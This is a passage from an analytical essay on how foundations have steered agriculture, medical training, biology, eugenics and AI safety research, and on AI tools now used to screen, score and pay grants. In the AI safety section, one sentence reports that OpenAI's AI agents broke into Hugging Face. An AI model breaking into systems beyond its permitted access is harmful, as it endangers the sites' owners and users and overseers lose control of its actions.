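The benefits were uneven from the start. Mexico's wheat grew mainly on large irrigated farms in the north-west, while most small farmers grew maize on rain-fed land. In Asia, farmers with wells and credit usually adopted the new seeds first, although smaller farmers in well-watered areas often caught up. People who relied on millet, sorghum or cassava waited decades for improved varieties, which raised yields less.

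In 1941, the geographer Carl Sauer warned the Rockefeller Foundation that American breeders might ruin Mexico's native crops by pushing commercial varieties. Farmers in many countries later stopped planting local varieties, and in India wheat and rice took over land that had grown millets and pulses. The international centres keep large collections of the old seeds, which preserves the genes for breeders but doesn't return the lost crops to people's diets.

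### A green revolution for Africa

Sub-Saharan Africa largely missed these gains. Its farmers grew many different crops, often ones that breeders had neglected, and only about 4% of the cropland was irrigated. In 2006 the Gates and Rockefeller foundations put up $150 million to start the Alliance for a Green Revolution in Africa, now known as AGRA. It has since received more than $1.5 billion, two-thirds of it from the Gates Foundation, according to *Bill Gates promised Africa a farm productivity revolution* (2026), an article by U.S. Right to Know, which campaigns against the industry AGRA promotes.

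AGRA trained crop scientists, helped start seed companies, supported village shops that sell seed and fertiliser, and advised governments on farm policy. African governments spent roughly $1 billion a year on subsidies for seed and fertiliser, far more than AGRA's budget. Irrigation, the third part of the package, got much less attention, so many farmers were buying seed and fertiliser without it.

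AGRA aimed to double yields and incomes for 30 million farming households and halve food insecurity by 2020 (Wise, 2026, *Requiem for Africa's Green Revolution*). It had earlier promised to double the incomes of 20 million farmers, according to archived copies of its website found by the broadcaster DW. To double yields in 14 years, farmers would have had to raise them by about 5% every year.

Timothy Wise, a researcher at Tufts University, first tested those targets in 2020. He had asked AGRA for its results that January, and he says staff promised but never sent them (IATP, the Institute for Agriculture and Trade Policy, published his account). So he used national statistics for 13 countries where AGRA had concentrated its work. Up to 2018, maize yields had risen by about 2% a year, yields of millet and cassava had fallen, and the number of undernourished people had grown by 31%. African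 and German campaign groups based a report on his research, Rosa Luxemburg Stiftung's *False Promises* (2020). They called on governments to stop subsidising the programme (The Ecologist's *Gates 'failing green revolution in Africa'*).

AGRA (2020) replied the next day that Wise had a history of "unfounded allegations", that nobody had peer-reviewed his work and that he had not asked AGRA to comment on his findings. Andrew Cox, a senior AGRA official, also complained to Tufts, which said the research met its academic standards. AGRA's better objection was that its budget was about 1% of development funding in Africa, so national statistics could not reveal its effect. Wise answered in an article for IATP that 30 million households were a majority of the farmers in those countries, and that doubling their yields would have shown up in any national figure.

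National statistics can show that AGRA missed its target, as Wise argues, but AGRA is right that they can't show whether it helped the farmers it reached. Wise later wrote in The Conversation that he was judging the whole effort to bring a green revolution to Africa, including the government subsidies, and he says in his 2026 update that AGRA is not mainly to blame.

The update covers 18 years, comparing averages for 2004–06 with averages for 2022–24.

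| Crop in the 13 countries | Production | Land harvested | Yield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maize | +139% | +71% | +40% |
| Rice | +190% | +93% | +51% |
| Soybeans | +253% | +187% | +24% |
| Millet | −27% | −12% | −17% |

Farmers grew much more maize and rice, but mostly by ploughing more land. AGRA had aimed for the opposite, which is also what Gollin and colleagues found for the earlier Green Revolution. Yields across the main staple foods rose by 25%, or 1.2% a year, slightly slower than in the 12 years before AGRA.

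Wise reports that the number of undernourished people in the 13 countries rose by 58%, to 150 million, but most of that increase reflects population growth. The undernourished share of the population fell slightly in most of the countries, and the number of undernourished people rose by 60% across sub-Saharan Africa. Wise also writes in his abstract that the number nearly doubled in the past six years, but his totals imply a rise of about a fifth. His favourable example is Senegal, which grew a wider range of crops, used less fertiliser and halved hunger. But he picked Senegal because it had succeeded, and one country chosen that way can't show which policy was responsible.

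Stronger evidence on yields comes from household surveys covering about 55,000 small farms in six countries between 2008 and 2019, which Wollburg, Bentze and colleagues (2024) analysed in *Crop yields fail to rise in smallholder farming systems in sub-Saharan Africa*. The researchers included Gollin, whose earlier paper had found such large gains from the Green Revolution. After allowing for weather, land, labour and other inputs, they estimated that productivity fell by 3.5% a year. Without Nigeria the trend was close to zero, and no version of the analysis showed overall growth. They caution that yields might have been even worse without the money spent on farming. So small farmers in these countries did not get a green revolution, but it is unclear how much AGRA's work changed their harvests.

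### The donors' own evaluation

In 2021 the research firm Mathematica evaluated AGRA's work since 2017. The Gates Foundation paid for the evaluation on behalf of a group of donors that also included the Rockefeller Foundation and the American, British and German governments. The target for this period was to raise incomes and food security for 9 million farmers directly and another 21 million indirectly.

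Blair, Kimbugwe and colleagues (2021), in *Partnership for Inclusive Agricultural Transformation in Africa, Final Evaluation*, did what Wise could not do with national data. In some countries they compared areas where AGRA worked with similar areas where it didn't, before and after it began. In others they matched farmers in the programme with similar farmers outside it. They found that:

- AGRA's direct work with farmers raised maize yields in two of the six countries studied, by 60% in Ethiopia and 14% in Nigeria. In Ghana, a national subsidy programme that AGRA had helped to design probably raised them too.
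- Maize sales rose only in Burkina Faso.
- The farmers who adopted the inputs and got better yields tended to be younger, male and relatively well off. Women headed just under 10% of the households AGRA targeted.
- AGRA had reached more than 10 million farmers but missed its main goal for incomes and food security.

AGRA's low budget for this work, about $10 in grants per farmer, is a partial excuse, and few farmers could get credit to buy the seed and fertiliser it recommended. Blair and colleagues were more positive about AGRA's policy work, which had sped up reforms such as new seed rules in Rwanda, Ghana and Nigeria. But AGRA's consultants had done much of the drafting, which left ministries with little reason to develop their own expertise.

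In its formal response, AGRA (2022) accepted that the results for farmers were mixed and called this "an expected outcome", citing drought, locusts and the pandemic. It also claimed yield gains of 6% in Ghana and 70% in Tanzania from its village advisers and their partners. Both figures appear in the evaluation, but Blair and colleagues could not distinguish either gain from chance.

A later Mathematica study, *AGRA Village-Based Advisors Evaluation* (Turianky and Froeling, 2025), looked at the advisers alone and surveyed 6,777 farmers in Kenya, Mozambique and Nigeria. Farmers trained by the advisers produced more than similar farmers by cultivating more land, but their yields per hectare were no higher. Household incomes did rise strongly in Mozambique, which is a real benefit for those families, though it isn't the change in farming that AGRA set out to bring about.

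### Could farmers have stopped it?

The two foundations decided to create AGRA and paid for its launch, though AGRA credits the idea for its work to Kofi Annan, then the United Nations secretary-general, and other African leaders. That claim has some basis, since Annan had called for a "uniquely African" green revolution in 2004 and became AGRA's chairman in 2007, and African governments adopted similar targets. But many African farmers' groups opposed AGRA's approach from the start. They wanted support for agroecology, which relies on mixed crops, healthy soil and locally saved seed more than on purchased inputs.

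Farmers could refuse to buy the seed for their own fields, and many stopped buying it when subsidies ended. But refusing gave them no say over the seed laws and subsidy budgets that AGRA helped governments write, which also affected farmers who had never dealt with AGRA. Farmers could try to vote out a government over those policies, but they had no vote on the foundations' grants. Blair and colleagues advised AGRA to involve farmers' and civil society groups earlier, before the main decisions.

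Critics struggled to get information. In September 2020, Wamunyima, Maina and Bassey complained in *African Organizations Demand Answers from AGRA*, on behalf of groups in Zambia, Kenya and Nigeria, that AGRA had attacked the researchers without providing evidence of its own. According to Wise's *AGRA Update*, AGRA published its internal evaluations only after U.S. Right to Know requested them from USAID under the US freedom of information law. The request worked because a government agency was among the donors. The law doesn't cover private foundations' files. Since then USAID has collapsed, and Britain and Germany have also cut or ended their support for AGRA, so this route to information has narrowed.

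African faith leaders asked the Gates Foundation in 2022 to stop promoting the model, and in 2024 they demanded reparations for ecological and social damage. U.S. Right to Know reports that the foundation has never replied publicly. Foundation staff eventually met the Alliance for Food Sovereignty in Africa, a network of farmers' and civil society groups. Its coordinator, Million Belay, said the staff had come "to convince us of the value of their approach".

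The donors made different funding decisions after the Mathematica evaluation. The Gates Foundation gave AGRA another $200 million in 2022. The Rockefeller Foundation stopped funding AGRA's core work and now supports only its annual conference. In 2022 AGRA also removed "Green Revolution" from its name and dropped its measurable targets for farmers' yields, incomes and food security. Agnes Kalibata, then its president, later explained that "the Green Revolution ship has sailed". AGRA's budget has nevertheless reached a record of more than $120 million a year, helped by $350 million over five years from the Mastercard Foundation for youth employment.

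African governments have opened similar failures to more scrutiny. They publish a scorecard every two years, and heads of state present it to the African Union's assembly. In the last round under the previous farming plan, none of the 45 countries that reported met the overall target, according to AKADEMIYA2063's *Keynote Address 9th Africa Agriculture Science Week*. Voters can compare the results with what their governments promised, although the scorecard has not produced better harvests.

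Both sides published assessments of AGRA's first twenty years in August 2026, and both had a stake in the answer. The Alliance for Food Sovereignty in Africa supported Wise's update and used it in its own report, *Green Revolution Has Failed Africa* (2026), in which Belay calls for public money to go to farmer-managed seed and more varied crops, and for farmers to be the "authors" of change. In its review, AGRA reports that cereal yields rose 40% and farmers' incomes doubled across Africa over the period, but concedes that the gains have not added up to transformation (Konde (2026), in *AGRA calls for a new deal centred on farmer prosperity*). The 40% figure excludes root crops such as cassava, whose yields fell. AGRA had not published a method for the income claim by early September, and Wise thinks it counts farmers' revenue without subtracting their rising costs.

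AGRA is preparing another five-year strategy. When Wise asked in June 2026 what the strategy would change for small farmers, AGRA's communications department referred him to its website and a forthcoming report.

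## How have foundations steered research and medical training?

Foundations pay for a small part of scientific research. Nonprofit organisations supplied about 6% of the $109 billion that American universities spent on research in 2023, and the federal government supplied 55%, according to the US National Science Foundation's survey of universities. The survey counts income from old endowments as the universities' own money, so philanthropy's full share is higher. But a single foundation can supply much of the money in a field that is new or that governments neglect. It can also influence a large profession cheaply by paying for a study that other people act on, as the Carnegie Foundation for the Advancement of Teaching did with American medical schools before the First World War.

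### The Flexner report

In 1908 the Carnegie Foundation hired Abraham Flexner, a former headmaster with no medical training, to assess the medical schools of the United States and Canada. Local doctors owned many of the schools, taught in them and earned part of their income from the fees. Flexner visited 155 schools in 18 months and treated Johns Hopkins as the standard, according to *Demolishing the Myth of the Default Human That Is Killing Black Mothers*. His 1910 report called for most of the schools to close.

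The Carnegie Foundation couldn't close a medical school, but state licensing boards could do so in effect by refusing to license its graduates, and the American Medical Association had already begun grading schools. The money for rebuilding came mainly from Rockefeller's General Education Board, which gave medical schools more than $80 million, most of it to a handful of them. The board hired Flexner in 1913, and he helped decide which schools could afford to meet the standard he had written. It wanted professors of clinical subjects to work full-time on a salary and give up the fees from their private patients. Johns Hopkins agreed and received $1.5 million, while Harvard refused and did not get the grant.

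The United States had about 160 medical schools in 1906 and about 80 by the early 1920s. About 30 had closed or merged before Flexner's report appeared, so the report accelerated a decline already under way. The surviving schools taught laboratory science and trained students in hospitals, which benefited patients.

Seven of the schools trained Black students, whom most other medical schools would not admit. Flexner wanted to keep two, Howard in Washington and Meharry in Nashville. The review *HBCUs and the Production of Doctors* quotes his description of the other five as "in no position to make any contribution of value". All five had closed by 1923.

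*Projected Estimates of African American Medical Graduates* (Campbell, Corral and colleagues, 2020) calculates how many doctors those five schools would have trained by 2019 if they had survived. It starts with each school's average class, which ranged from about 3 to 11 graduates a year, and lets it grow to a maximum of 100. The steady version adds 0.9 graduates to the class each year, based on growth at Howard and Meharry since 1930. The rapid version adds 1.3, the rate at Morehouse School of Medicine in Atlanta since 1985. The paper also runs both versions for only Leonard Medical School and the University of West Tennessee, which stayed open longest after the report.

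| Schools assumed to survive | Extra graduates by 2019, steady growth | Extra graduates by 2019, rapid growth | Extra Black graduates in 2019 alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five | 27,773 | 35,315 | 355 (29% more) |
| Leonard and West Tennessee | 10,587 | 13,403 | 142 (11% more) |

The steady figures are probably too high. Howard and Meharry together grew by 0.9 graduates a year, or about half that each, but the calculation applies the full 0.9 to each closed school. Halving the rate reduces the totals to roughly 15,500 for five schools and 6,200 for two. The totals also include graduates of all races, because reliable records of students' race before the 1970s are scarce.

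It is also uncertain how many of the schools would have survived without the report. They were short of money, and their students were often poor and came from segregated schools. Enrolment had started to fall in 1906, when medical schools began to require a full high school education. Knoxville Medical College closed in 1910, the year of the report, and Flint, in New Orleans, closed in 1911, too soon for a loss of foundation grants to have been a major cause. There is a stronger case that the foundations contributed to the closures of Leonard in 1918 and West Tennessee in 1923, because Rockefeller money was transforming their competitors by then. *The Xavier Ochsner College of Medicine*, an article about a planned medical school, nevertheless ranks Flexner as the most influential cause of the closures. Campbell and colleagues call the report a turning point but describe the effect of keeping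 the schools open as "a matter of conjecture".

Correction was very slow. The General Education Board later gave large grants to Meharry, and from the 1940s to the 1960s the country depended on Howard and Meharry to train about 90% of its Black doctors. *The Disappearance of Black Men From Medicine* (Webb-Detiege, 2024) reports that Black men made up 2.7% of American doctors in 1940 and 2.6% in 2018. In 2024 Michael Bloomberg's foundation gave $600 million to the four existing Black medical schools. The planned Xavier Ochsner college would return a Black medical school to New Orleans more than a century after Flint closed.

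### Warren Weaver and molecular biology

Flexner's report changed how schools taught existing knowledge. The Rockefeller Foundation later tried to change what biologists studied. In 1932 it put Warren Weaver, a mathematician from the University of Wisconsin, in charge of its natural sciences division. Weaver wanted to apply the tools of physics and chemistry to "the problems of living matter" (quoted in the foundation's *Warren Weaver comes to the Foundation*). The federal government then funded very little university research, so a scientist who needed an expensive instrument had few other sources of money.

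Weaver visited laboratories, introduced researchers to one another and chose people whose work fitted his plan. He then funded their staff and equipment, such as X-ray machines for studying protein structure and centrifuges fast enough to separate large molecules. The Linda Hall Library, a science library in Kansas City, says Weaver in essence decided which projects got the division's money. The programme ran from 1933 to 1951, according to the Rockefeller Archive Center. Weaver named the new field "molecular biology" in 1938.

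Fifteen of the 18 Nobel Prizes awarded for molecular biology between 1954 and 1965 went to people the foundation had funded. Weaver noted that the support had come, on average, more than 19 years before the prize, so the foundation wasn't simply backing scientists who were already famous. However, it funded so many good laboratories that any list of winners was likely to include many of its grantees.

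Historians disagree about how far the Rockefeller Foundation's money directed the science. The most generous account, *Rockefeller Foundation Establishes Molecular Biology* by the Philanthropy Roundtable, a donors' association, credits the foundation with rooting the field "almost singlehandedly". In 1976 Robert Kohler found that Weaver's policies had "deeply influenced several disciplines", biochemistry above all. In 1982 Pnina Abir-Am challenged the idea that the programme had produced molecular biology. She argued that Weaver favoured projects that brought physicists' equipment into biology and passed over more original theoretical work, including a proposed institute at Cambridge. Edward Yoxen replied that the transfer of equipment was less central to the programme than she had claimed.

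In *The Molecular Vision of Life* (1993), Lily Kay argued that the Rockefeller Foundation had a great deal of influence, and she was uneasy about it. She described the foundation and the California Institute of Technology, one of its main grantees, as private centres of power that shaped the scientific agenda. She thought the foundation's interest in molecules came partly from a hope of managing human behaviour. Weaver's early reports to the trustees give this some support. In one, he asked whether genetics might become good enough to breed "superior men".

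Britain's Medical Research Council, a public body, paid for most of the work that led to the discovery of DNA's structure in 1953, but the Rockefeller Foundation had earlier helped both laboratories involved. Weaver seems to have sped up the development of the methods and trained many of the people without determining what they would find. Scientists who wanted to study whole organisms had a harder time getting funded, and nobody can say what they would have discovered with the same money.

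This programme was unusually self-correcting. According to the Philanthropy Roundtable, industry and public agencies were supporting the research by 1951, so the foundation closed the programme and moved money into agriculture. A biologist Weaver had turned down could then apply to the National Institutes of Health or the new National Science Foundation.

### Eugenics

Eugenics was the attempt to improve human populations by controlling who had children. Its main American research centre depended on another Carnegie charity, the Carnegie Institution of Washington. The zoologist Charles Davenport won the institution's support for a biological station at Cold Spring Harbor, New York. In 1910 he persuaded Mary Harriman, a railway magnate's widow, to pay for a Eugenics Record Office there. She funded the office for seven years and then gave it to the Carnegie Institution with an endowment of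 $500,000, according to the DNA Learning Center's *Notes on the history of the Eugenics Record Office (2)*. John D. Rockefeller also contributed.

The office sent fieldworkers to asylums and family homes to draw up family trees. They recorded epilepsy, poverty and "feeblemindedness" as if each passed simply from parent to child. Harry Laughlin, who ran the office day to day, drafted a model law for compulsory sterilisation and testified in Congress in favour of the 1924 immigration limits. Virginia based a law on Laughlin's model, which the Supreme Court upheld in 1927, and American states eventually sterilised more than 60,000 people.

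Over 29 years the Eugenics Record Office cost only a little over $1 million, about as much as Rockefeller's hookworm campaign, and income from Harriman's endowment covered nearly all of the Carnegie Institution's expense (the DNA Learning Center's *Notes on the history of the Eugenics Record Office (6)*). The institution's leaders therefore had little financial reason to reconsider the work. They also had donor intent as a reason to continue, since the institution had accepted the endowment as a trust for that purpose.

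Other scientists didn't stop it for a long time either. Carnegie Science, the Carnegie Institution's successor, admits in its *Statement on Eugenics Research* that its researchers helped to lead the movement for more than 30 years, with the support of mainstream American science. By the end of the 1920s, many geneticists considered the office's methods unscientific. In 1935 a review panel convened by the institution agreed, but the office stayed open until Vannevar Bush, who became the institution's president in 1939, made Laughlin retire and closed it that December. The institution's remaining involvement in eugenics ended by 1944, according to the Hudson Institute's *Carnegie's Midnight Confession*, which argues that the institution's later apology understated its role.

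The Rockefeller Foundation also paid for research in Germany from the 1920s, including at the Munich psychiatric institute where Ernst Rüdin worked. Rüdin helped shape the Nazi sterilisation law of 1933. Some of the foundation's German grants for research on heredity continued after Hitler took power.

The Carnegie Institution could stop the research because it had a board, a competent panel and a president willing to act. But these people were responsible for the quality of the science and weren't accountable to the patients affected by the sterilisation laws. Closing the office didn't repeal those laws, and several states kept sterilising people into the 1970s.

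### One funder in AI safety

AI safety research, which aims to keep advanced AI from causing serious harm, is now in a position somewhat like biology's in the 1930s. The field's largest philanthropic funder, Coefficient Giving, gets most of its money from Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, Coefficient Giving staff member lukeprog (2026) expected the organization to move about $1 billion from Good Ventures into AI grants in 2026.

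Estimates of Coefficient Giving's share of AI safety funding depend on which funding they include. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* traces about $336 million to it since 2017, or 30 to 40% of tracked funding for AI safety research from all sources. Benjamin Todd, of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, counted only philanthropic money and in early 2025 put Good Ventures' share above 50%. He added that many organisations in the field got around 80% of their budgets from Good Ventures. By comparison, all nonprofits together supply 6% of the funding for American university research.

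Only 30 to 60 people worldwide investigate and recommend AI safety grants, according to a rough estimate from March 2026. Some developers hope to relieve this shortage with AI tools. lukeprog expected a new grantmaker at Coefficient Giving to direct more than $30 million in the first year, and possibly more than $100 million. The organisation routinely hires fewer people than it plans to, although it received over 1,500 applications, according to a rejection email that one applicant posted.

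Coefficient Giving also increasingly works as Weaver did. Its staff decide what the field lacks, find someone to start an organisation that would supply it, and help that person begin. *Project Tailwind*, its public call for founders, is part of this effort. The method can fill gaps quickly, but it makes which organisations exist depend partly on the funder's view of the danger.

Critics worry that the whole field will adopt a single funder's theory. The largest funders are mainly concerned with catastrophes, especially people losing control of advanced AI. Money may be harder to find for researchers who think the greater danger is a government or company using AI to seize power, and for campaigners who want to halt AI development. According to Todd, Good Ventures had stopped funding several kinds of work by early 2025, including the work of many Republican-leaning think tanks and research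 on whether digital minds could be conscious. Each decision may have been sensible, but the groups affected had few other large donors to approach.

Jack Lewars, who advises wealthy donors, compares a dominant funder's position to a monopsony, a market with only one buyer. In *Two Coefficient Givings beat one twice as big* (2026), he proposes testing for concentration by asking whether anyone else could become a grantee's main funder if the current one left. For many of Coefficient Giving's grantees, he thinks the answer is no. He has sat in strategy meetings where people asked "what will Coefficient Giving think of that?" Lewars runs a small fund and admits to a conflict of interest, since he would gain if donors spread their money more widely. But Coefficient Giving largely accepts the point. In *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025), it says that other donors "can correct our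 blind spots", and it advises more than 20 of them.

The funder's defence is that it paid for useful work when hardly anyone else would. In 2019 it gave $250,000 to a training programme that some students were running as a side project. The programme, now called MATS, had five fellows in its first full cohort and now trains about 100 people at a time. The funder also supported Epoch AI, which publishes data on AI progress that companies have little commercial reason to collect, and Theorem, which began as a nonprofit developing ways to prove that software is correct. In October 2026 Anthropic announced that its Claude model, in a project with Theorem, had produced machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries.

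These are good results, and in 2019 there were few other funders to ask, but the funder picked the examples. Coefficient Giving admits that it was slow to expand technical safety research as AI improved, and says it was glad a smaller independent fund was already supporting such work. In 2017 it gave OpenAI $30 million, a grant that one commenter on lukeprog's post called "fairly terrible with the benefit of hindsight".

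One serious argument against having many funders is that it raises the chance that somebody pays for a harmful project. If each funder can act alone, only the most optimistic one has to be convinced. Lewars accepts this and concludes that the field needs a handful of large, professional funders who share their assessments. That seems a reasonable compromise, since a single funder can also be too optimistic, and then nobody else can make up for the mistake.

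Coefficient Giving at least faces questions in public. The writer Scott Alexander, who sometimes helps another fund choose grants, asked how money could be unused when he could name five organisations that could each use another $10 million. lukeprog replied, without discussing particular groups, that some organisations want money from other donors, some proposals fall below Coefficient Giving's standard, and others wait because no one has time to investigate them. Another commenter pointed out that Coefficient Giving had already funded almost all of the five. Flexner's five schools had no such exchange with the General Education Board, but the questioners on the forum could not make Coefficient Giving change a grant.

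The field also depends financially on the companies it studies. After OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, OpenAI brought in the nonprofit Redwood Research to help investigate. Redwood runs on a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving, according to *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026). *One of Anthropic's Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy* (Jacobine, 2026) excerpts a New York Times article reporting that Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic and a non-voting observer on its board, and that his stake was expected to be worth billions when the company went public. He has said publicly that AI is advancing too quickly for society to control.

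New donors from Anthropic and OpenAI could end Coefficient Giving's dominance, but much of their wealth is in the same few companies. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, asks what would happen to the field if those companies lost 80% of their value within two years. Existing and new funders would probably have to cut grants at the same time.

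## How much of giving do AI systems already decide?

Software developers now offer to solve shortages of grantmakers like Coefficient Giving's, and some funders have accepted for parts of the job. An AI system can find options for a funder, check applicants, screen some of them out, score the rest, recommend winners, pay them, or choose the goals that the money serves. Each step usually decides more than the one before it. As of late 2026, AI systems help find options and check applicants, remove some applicants from at least one large competition, and pay recipients only in tiny experiments. No foundation appears to have let an AI system choose its causes.

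Alex Novikau, an aid worker who runs one of the experiments, objects to treating delegation as a simple line from advice to full control, because giving involves many decisions, each with its own stakes. The objection is fair, since a tool that removes dozens of applicants from a competition for million-euro grants decides more than an agent that pays out six dollars, even though payment comes later in the process.

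### Finding options and checking applicants

Overhang is a research tool under development at Renaissance Philanthropy, a nonprofit that designs and runs funds for donors. A user describes a problem, and AI agents search the published research and sort thousands of possible interventions into categories. With an expert's input, the system ranks the interventions on a chosen measure, such as cost per life saved, and then examines the leading candidates in depth. Its reports list sources, assumptions, estimates and confidence levels.

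One test question was whether donors should promote potassium-enriched salt to prevent heart disease. To answer it carefully, a person would combine dozens of trials, estimate how much disease the salt could prevent, model the cost and compare it with the best alternatives. Renaissance Philanthropy's *A Trillion-Dollar Industry Deserves a Better Engine* estimates that this would take a person weeks and Overhang days. Overhang proposed three ways to spend the money, with a cost per life saved for each and the political and behavioural barriers.

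Overhang ranked ideas for preserving Arctic sea ice, such as brightening ocean clouds, by how many square kilometres of ice they might save each year. Its builders report "significant overlap" with a document that climate experts had spent months writing. This is good evidence that Overhang is fast, but weaker evidence that its ranking was right, since it and the experts probably drew on much of the same literature.

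Overhang's builders acknowledge that its models have poor judgement, give different results under different settings, and produce figures with more decimal places than the evidence supports. The models also tend to favour conventional ideas that already have funding, although the tool is meant to find neglected ones. Renaissance Philanthropy therefore wants people to make the final choice and uses Overhang mainly to avoid missing ideas, but those people may never see an idea that the system misses.

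Value judgements can also enter at this early step. When the builders asked about crop losses from rodents, Overhang expressed the suffering that rat poison causes in terms of comparable lives saved. Any such figure depends on how animal suffering is weighed against lives, and a programme officer who reads only the final ranking could easily miss that judgement.

Checking applicants is more routine. Grant Guardian, a free tool from the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, uses Anthropic's Claude to extract figures from a charity's tax return or audited accounts. It then produces a scorecard weighted to each funder's priorities, so a funder worried about repeated annual losses can make them count for more. By July 2025, 189 grantmakers had taken it up, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *How Foundations Are Using AI to Vet Grantees* (2025). A United Way branch in Philadelphia, which was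 reviewing 100 grantees before renewing their grants, estimated that a report took two or three minutes, compared with the hours its analysts had spent.

The McGovern Foundation's president says the tool "doesn't make a decision". The GitLab Foundation also uses the tool, and when an application gets a bad result, staff ask the applicant for more context instead of ruling the application out. The foundation tells applicants about the tool in its handbook. The United Way branch intended to publish a policy telling its grantees about the tool but had not yet done so.

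National research funders in China, Russia, Canada and Norway also use software to match proposals with reviewers. *Funding by Algorithm*, a handbook for funders by Newman-Griffis, Woods and colleagues, covers this practice. In some of these systems, people seem to have no part in the matching, according to *AI-assisted prescreening of biomedical research proposals* by Carbonell Cortés, Parra-Rojas and colleagues (2024). The Russian Science Foundation wanted automated matching partly to limit the influence of panel chairs.

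### Screening at the "la Caixa" Foundation

The clearest case of an AI system affecting who gets money comes from the "la Caixa" Foundation in Barcelona, one of the largest charities in southern Europe. Its main biomedical programme offers three-year grants of up to €1 million to researchers in Spain and Portugal. It receives 500 to 700 applications in a typical year and funds about one in twenty. Some 200 outside experts score the proposals from 1 to 8, and about 80 applicants go on to interviews. Reviewers had complained that too many of the proposals were immature, so the foundation added a screening step before peer review:

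1. Engineers train three small language models on the full text of past proposals and the scores that reviewers gave them. They leave out the applicants' names and institutions.
2. Each model sorts every new proposal into a bottom, middle or top class. In 2023 the bottom class covered scores below 5.54.
3. If all three models place a proposal in the bottom class, the system flags it.
4. Two people who have served on past selection committees read each flagged proposal quickly. If either has a reasonable doubt, it goes to full peer review with the others.

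Any disagreement among the models therefore helps the applicant. But their agreement is weaker evidence than three independent opinions would be, because all three were trained on the same scores and two are versions of the same model. As the foundation told its reviewers, the models only detect statistical similarities to past proposals, so they may flag a good idea because it is unusual.

Carbonell Cortés and colleagues, who work for the foundation and its contractors, report the results of the first two rounds. The 2025 figures come from a report in *Nature*, which Briefly's *When AI rejects your grant proposal* excerpts.

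| Round | Applications | Flagged by the models | Rescued by reviewers | Removed before peer review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 (trial) | 546 | 116 | 30 | 86, on paper only |
| 2023 | 493 | 98 | 35 | 63 |
| 2025 | 714 | 122 | 46 | 76 |

In 2022 every proposal still went through normal peer review, so the foundation could see which winners the new system would have rejected. Of the 86 proposals the system would have removed, one won a grant, an error rate of just over 1%. About 5% of all applicants win, so 86 proposals chosen at random would have included about four winners. The screening was clearly better than chance, but it would still have excluded one of the programme's roughly 27 winners. Because this estimate is based on a single error, the true rate could be quite different.

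The human check did not catch the mistake, because both reviewers had agreed to discard the proposal. They also wanted to discard another eventual winner that the models had not flagged. Both projects were unlike those the programme usually funds, so the quick human reading seems to share the models' weakness in judging unusual proposals.

The reviewers rescued 26% of the proposals the models flagged in 2022 and 38% in 2025. None of the proposals rescued in 2022 reached the interviews. Only one did in 2023, and it did not win a grant, so the human check did not change who was funded in 2022 or 2023.

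Since 2023 the foundation has had no direct way to count how many would-be winners it removes, because removed proposals get no peer review. Some indirect evidence comes from proposals that only one or two of the models put in the bottom class. These still go to peer review, and in 2023 only one of them reached the interviews, and it did not win. A foundation employee, Ines Bouzón-Arnáiz, told Nature that the removed proposals "have no chance of being finally selected". The 2022 trial does not support a claim that strong. The foundation could test it by sending a few randomly chosen proposals that would otherwise be removed to full review each year.

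The savings are modest. *Can Large Language Models Evaluate Grant Proposal Quality?* (Sandström and Thelwall, 2026) reports that a full review takes three experts, so removing 76 proposals in 2025 saved about 228 detailed reviews but required 244 quick ones. Many of the trial's reviewers doubted that the savings justified the effort and suggested a lottery among the proposals that pass the screening. The foundation declined because about 30% of the proposals that reach peer review are still immature and it relies heavily on the interviews. In 2020, interviews moved the average finalist almost four places in a field of twelve, which also shows how much human rankings can change.

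In 2024, Carbonell Cortés and colleagues wrote that applicants could not appeal against removal. They called this their major point of concern and wanted the foundation to create an appeals process. Carbonell Cortés and Bouzon Arnaiz describe other ways the foundation uses AI, including to match reviewers and to help revise evaluation reports.

### Scoring and recommending

Ranking good proposals is harder than screening out weak ones, and there is little public evidence on how well AI does it. Sandström and Thelwall had several language models score 142 fellowship applications that Swedish medical researchers submitted in 1994, for which the experts' scores are public under Swedish law. On a scale where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation, the models' scores had an average correlation of 0.22 with the experts' scores. The best model reached 0.33 using only titles and summaries,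 which is about half the agreement between the experts.

The test used medium-sized models that a funder could run on its own computers to keep applications confidential, so its results are weak evidence about the strongest systems of late 2026. The applications were also more than thirty years old. Sandström and Thelwall think such models might help sort applications or break ties.

Stanford Impact Labs, a university funder of research on social problems, got better results with a more elaborate system. The funder receives more than 70 short proposals a year, which academics, practitioners and staff narrow to about 15. In its trial, AI agents wrote a literature review and several analyses of each proposal. Another agent then compared proposals two at a time, more than a thousand times, and gave a reason for each verdict. A formula used to rate chess players turned the results into a ranking.

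An AI system tested on more than 200 grant applications from the previous four years was about as good as the human reviewers at picking the proposals that eventually won, according to Stanford Impact Labs' *Responsible AI to Accelerate Research Funding*. It took two days and cost about $200, while the usual process costs about $3,000. The comparison favours the humans somewhat, because their rankings had helped to decide the winners. The test measured only how well the system predicted the funder's past choices, and nobody checked whether the projects it preferred would have done more good.

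The trial also affected real decisions in the 2025–26 round, when Stanford Impact Labs' decision-makers saw the AI reports before settling the shortlist and used them to help decide on borderline proposals. Applicants can opt out, and the funder says people will continue to review every proposal. The funder found that the system might change the outcome more for some fields and methods than for others, but could not yet tell whether that was bias or better judgement.

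Deep Funding, a scheme for supporting open-source software around the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, gives AI models a larger role. It divides money among interdependent software projects based on how much credit each deserves. Competing AI models estimate all the shares and a human jury checks a random sample, according to Gitcoin, which funds such software. The jury therefore judges the models' overall accuracy, and most individual shares go unchecked.

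### Paying, and choosing the goals

On Novikau's platform, zooidfund, AI agents choose the recipients and pay them. Aid organisations and people in need post campaigns. A donor's agent browses the campaigns, weighs the evidence and sends digital dollars from its own wallet directly to a campaign's creator, so the platform never holds the money. The *zooidfund* page on ClawHub, where users can install the software, warns that nobody has verified the campaigns' claims.

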